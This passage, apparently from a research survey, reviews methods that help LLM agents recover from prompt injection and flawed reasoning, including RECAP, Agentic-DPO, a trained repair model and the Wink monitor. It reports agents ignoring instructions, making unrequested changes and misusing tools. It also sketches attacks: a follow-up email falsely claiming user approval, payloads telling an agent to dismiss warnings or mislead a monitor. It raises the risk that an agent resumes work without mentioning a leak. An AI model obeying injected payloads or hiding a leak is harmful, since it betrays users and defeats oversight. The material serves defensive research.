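RECAP therefore improved safety without the increase in refusals that ordinary reinforcement learning caused. This worked only when the supplied reasoning was flawed. Supplying safe reasoning gave worse results than supplying none, presumably because the model could earn its reward by continuing it. Safety also suffered when every harmful request came with flawed reasoning, since the model then got no practice at starting to reason safely on its own.

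Peng and colleagues also tested whether the recovery would last. After the model replied, they told it to disregard the discussion so far and start again, and then inserted the same flawed reasoning. After three rounds, safe replies had fallen from 79 to 70 percent with ordinary training, but only from 99 to 97 percent with RECAP. Most of the decline with ordinary training came in the second round.

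This counts as recovery in the sense of raising $r$, but the model recovers from flawed reasoning rather than from a harmful action. Another model wrote that reasoning, and the user openly asked for something harmful, whereas a hijacked agent has a harmless request from its user and a record of an action it has already taken. RECAP might help an agent override a thought such as "I should forward this invoice too", but the tests involved no tools, so they can't show whether it would.

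### Practicing recovery from ordinary mistakes

*Agentic-DPO* (2026) takes an agent's correct run and inserts a wrong tool call and its result before a randomly chosen step. It then trains the model to acknowledge the mistake in a short thought and take the original correct step. Context preference learning also trains on histories that contain poor choices, but it favors whatever the model would do with a shorter context.

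The inserted mistakes leave the correct next step unchanged. If the agent was about to look up a customer's order, it should still do so after an irrelevant search. But if an injection made the agent forward an invoice, the agent should tell the user about the leak before it continues. Training agents to recover from injections would therefore need new correct steps as well as new mistakes.

Models can also get better at recovering without this kind of practice. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) reports that extra training on filling in missing code helped a 14-billion-parameter coding agent recover from errors. The share of runs with an error that still ended in a working solution rose from 24.8 to 28.8 percent.

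### A test that begins after the agent has obeyed

In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) tested recovery after an injection had driven an agent off task. They trained a small second model to repair the run and left the agent's own model unchanged. The second model starts at the step an outside detector flags as the likely start of the trouble and works backward. It judges whether each step served the user's task and lists any changes the agent made to files, accounts or other data. Once it finds several acceptable steps in a row, it stops searching and chooses whether to return the agent to an earlier point or call a human.

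The main tests used 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with GPT-4o as the agent. In the first test, the injected task involved only reading data. The agent completed 35.3 percent of its goals without an attack, and none after the injection without intervention. A trained repair model with 2 billion parameters raised completion after the injection to 27.5 percent, while the same model without training left it at zero.

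In a second test, the payload remained somewhere the agent would read it again, such as a mailbox, so the repair model also had to write a warning. GPT-4o then completed 35.0 percent of its goals, compared with 42.5 percent without an attack. GPT-4o mini recovered less well, completing 7.5 percent compared with 20.0 percent, because it often failed to use the warning.

The agent's complete failure without repair fits the view that injected goals persist, but the payload was still in its history, and the experimenters had chosen attacks that forced it off task. The successful recoveries came from deleting the hijacked steps, so they don't show whether an agent could learn to stop if those steps remained in its history.

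A researcher could measure recovery by saving runs right after the first hijacked step and continuing each one separately, once with the original model and once with a trained version. Both continuations would start from the same payload and record, so any difference in later hijacked steps would reflect a difference in recovery.

### Steering an agent during a run

Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) built Wink, a system that tries to correct coding agents during a run without retraining them or deleting their history. In about 29 percent of the coding agent runs they sampled at Meta, they found misbehavior that included ignoring instructions, making unrequested changes, repeating the same action and misusing tools. Wink has a second model inspect the run every few steps. When it finds a problem, it adds a message telling the agent what to do differently. In one run, the user had asked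 for a particular code-review tool, but the agent began reviewing the code by hand. After Wink's message, the agent used the tool and finished the task.

An AI judge examined 10,554 runs with interventions, looking at up to 15 steps after each message. Agents recovered in 85 percent of runs overall, 91 percent of those with one message, and 79 percent of those with several. The 91 percent figure is partly a result of how the runs were sorted, since an agent that doesn't recover is likely to receive another message and move into the second group. Some agents would also have recovered without a message, and Nanda and colleagues saw cases in which the agent had corrected itself before a delayed message arrived.

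Comparisons with randomly chosen control groups found smaller effects. Inspections detected misbehavior 15.1 percent of the time with messages and 18.6 percent without them. In a separate 15-day experiment, engineers intervened 4.2 percent less often per session when Wink was active. These results are better evidence of the messages' effect and suggest a modest benefit.

Ignoring the message was the most common reason agents didn't recover, accounting for 37 percent of the cases examined. A hijacked agent might do the same if the payload included an instruction to expect false warnings. The payload might also mislead the second model, which reads the transcript too. El Hamraoui and colleagues list resistance to this as a requirement for any repair system. Wink's tests involved ordinary misbehavior, so they don't measure either risk.

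### Unfamiliar attacks

A model may learn to recognize the attacks in its training data without learning to resist others. Wang and colleagues tested this with RL-Hammer, which trains a separate attacking model against each target. After 20 rounds of training, attacks succeeded in 98.5 percent of tests against the original Llama model, 69.5 percent against Meta-SecAlign, and 17.5 percent against the model trained with Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning. For Qwen3-8B, the same fine-tuning lowered the rate from 59.5 to 17.0 percent. When the reflections left out the comparison between the expert's action and the model's own, the rate was 65.0 percent, so learning only to restate the goal and point out the injection gave no protection here.

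That is a large improvement, but an attacker who can adapt still succeeds about one time in six. The tests were also single-step and ended when the model obeyed or resisted. Attacks aimed at recovery could look different, such as a second email that might thank the agent for the first invoice and say that the user had approved the rest.

### Runs longer than the training examples

The runs used in Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning averaged about six steps. RECAP worked best with about 500 words of flawed reasoning, and both safety and helpfulness declined at 700 words. Yin and colleagues say that FATE still has to cover longer runs.

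The number of hijacked steps in the training histories matters especially if an injected goal strengthens over the run. Suppose the chance of recovery is $0.3/k$ after the $k$-th hijacked step in a row. Training on histories with one hijacked step might raise the chance after the first step from 0.3 to 0.9 but leave the chance after the tenth at 0.03. Most agents would then recover at once, but the few that didn't could remain hijacked for a long time. Work on many-shot attacks gives some reason for concern, because fine-tuning against attacks with up to ten harmful examples didn't stop longer attacks from working. Recovery training should therefore include histories with many hijacked steps as well as histories with one.

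### Actions that the agent can't undo

DAgger's guarantee also depends on whether mistakes are reversible. It is essentially the linear bound $uT\epsilon$ from the theory of compounding errors, where $u$ is the most damage a single mistake can do, and it is useful only if $u$ stays small. If even the expert can't repair the damage, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps $T$. The bound then grows with $T^2$, which is no better than the guarantee for ordinary imitation.

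El Hamraoui and colleagues avoid this problem by sending a run to a human whenever the hijacked agent has changed anything outside its transcript. They plan to let the repair model reverse some changes itself, for example by deleting a file the agent created, but a human would still have to deal with a forwarded invoice.

The training reward has to reflect this. In FATE, a correction must largely complete the user's task to qualify for training, which discourages needless refusal. The same rule could exclude a run in which the agent forwards an invoice, realizes its mistake, and stops to warn the user. An agent trained only to finish the task might learn to resume its summaries without mentioning the leak.
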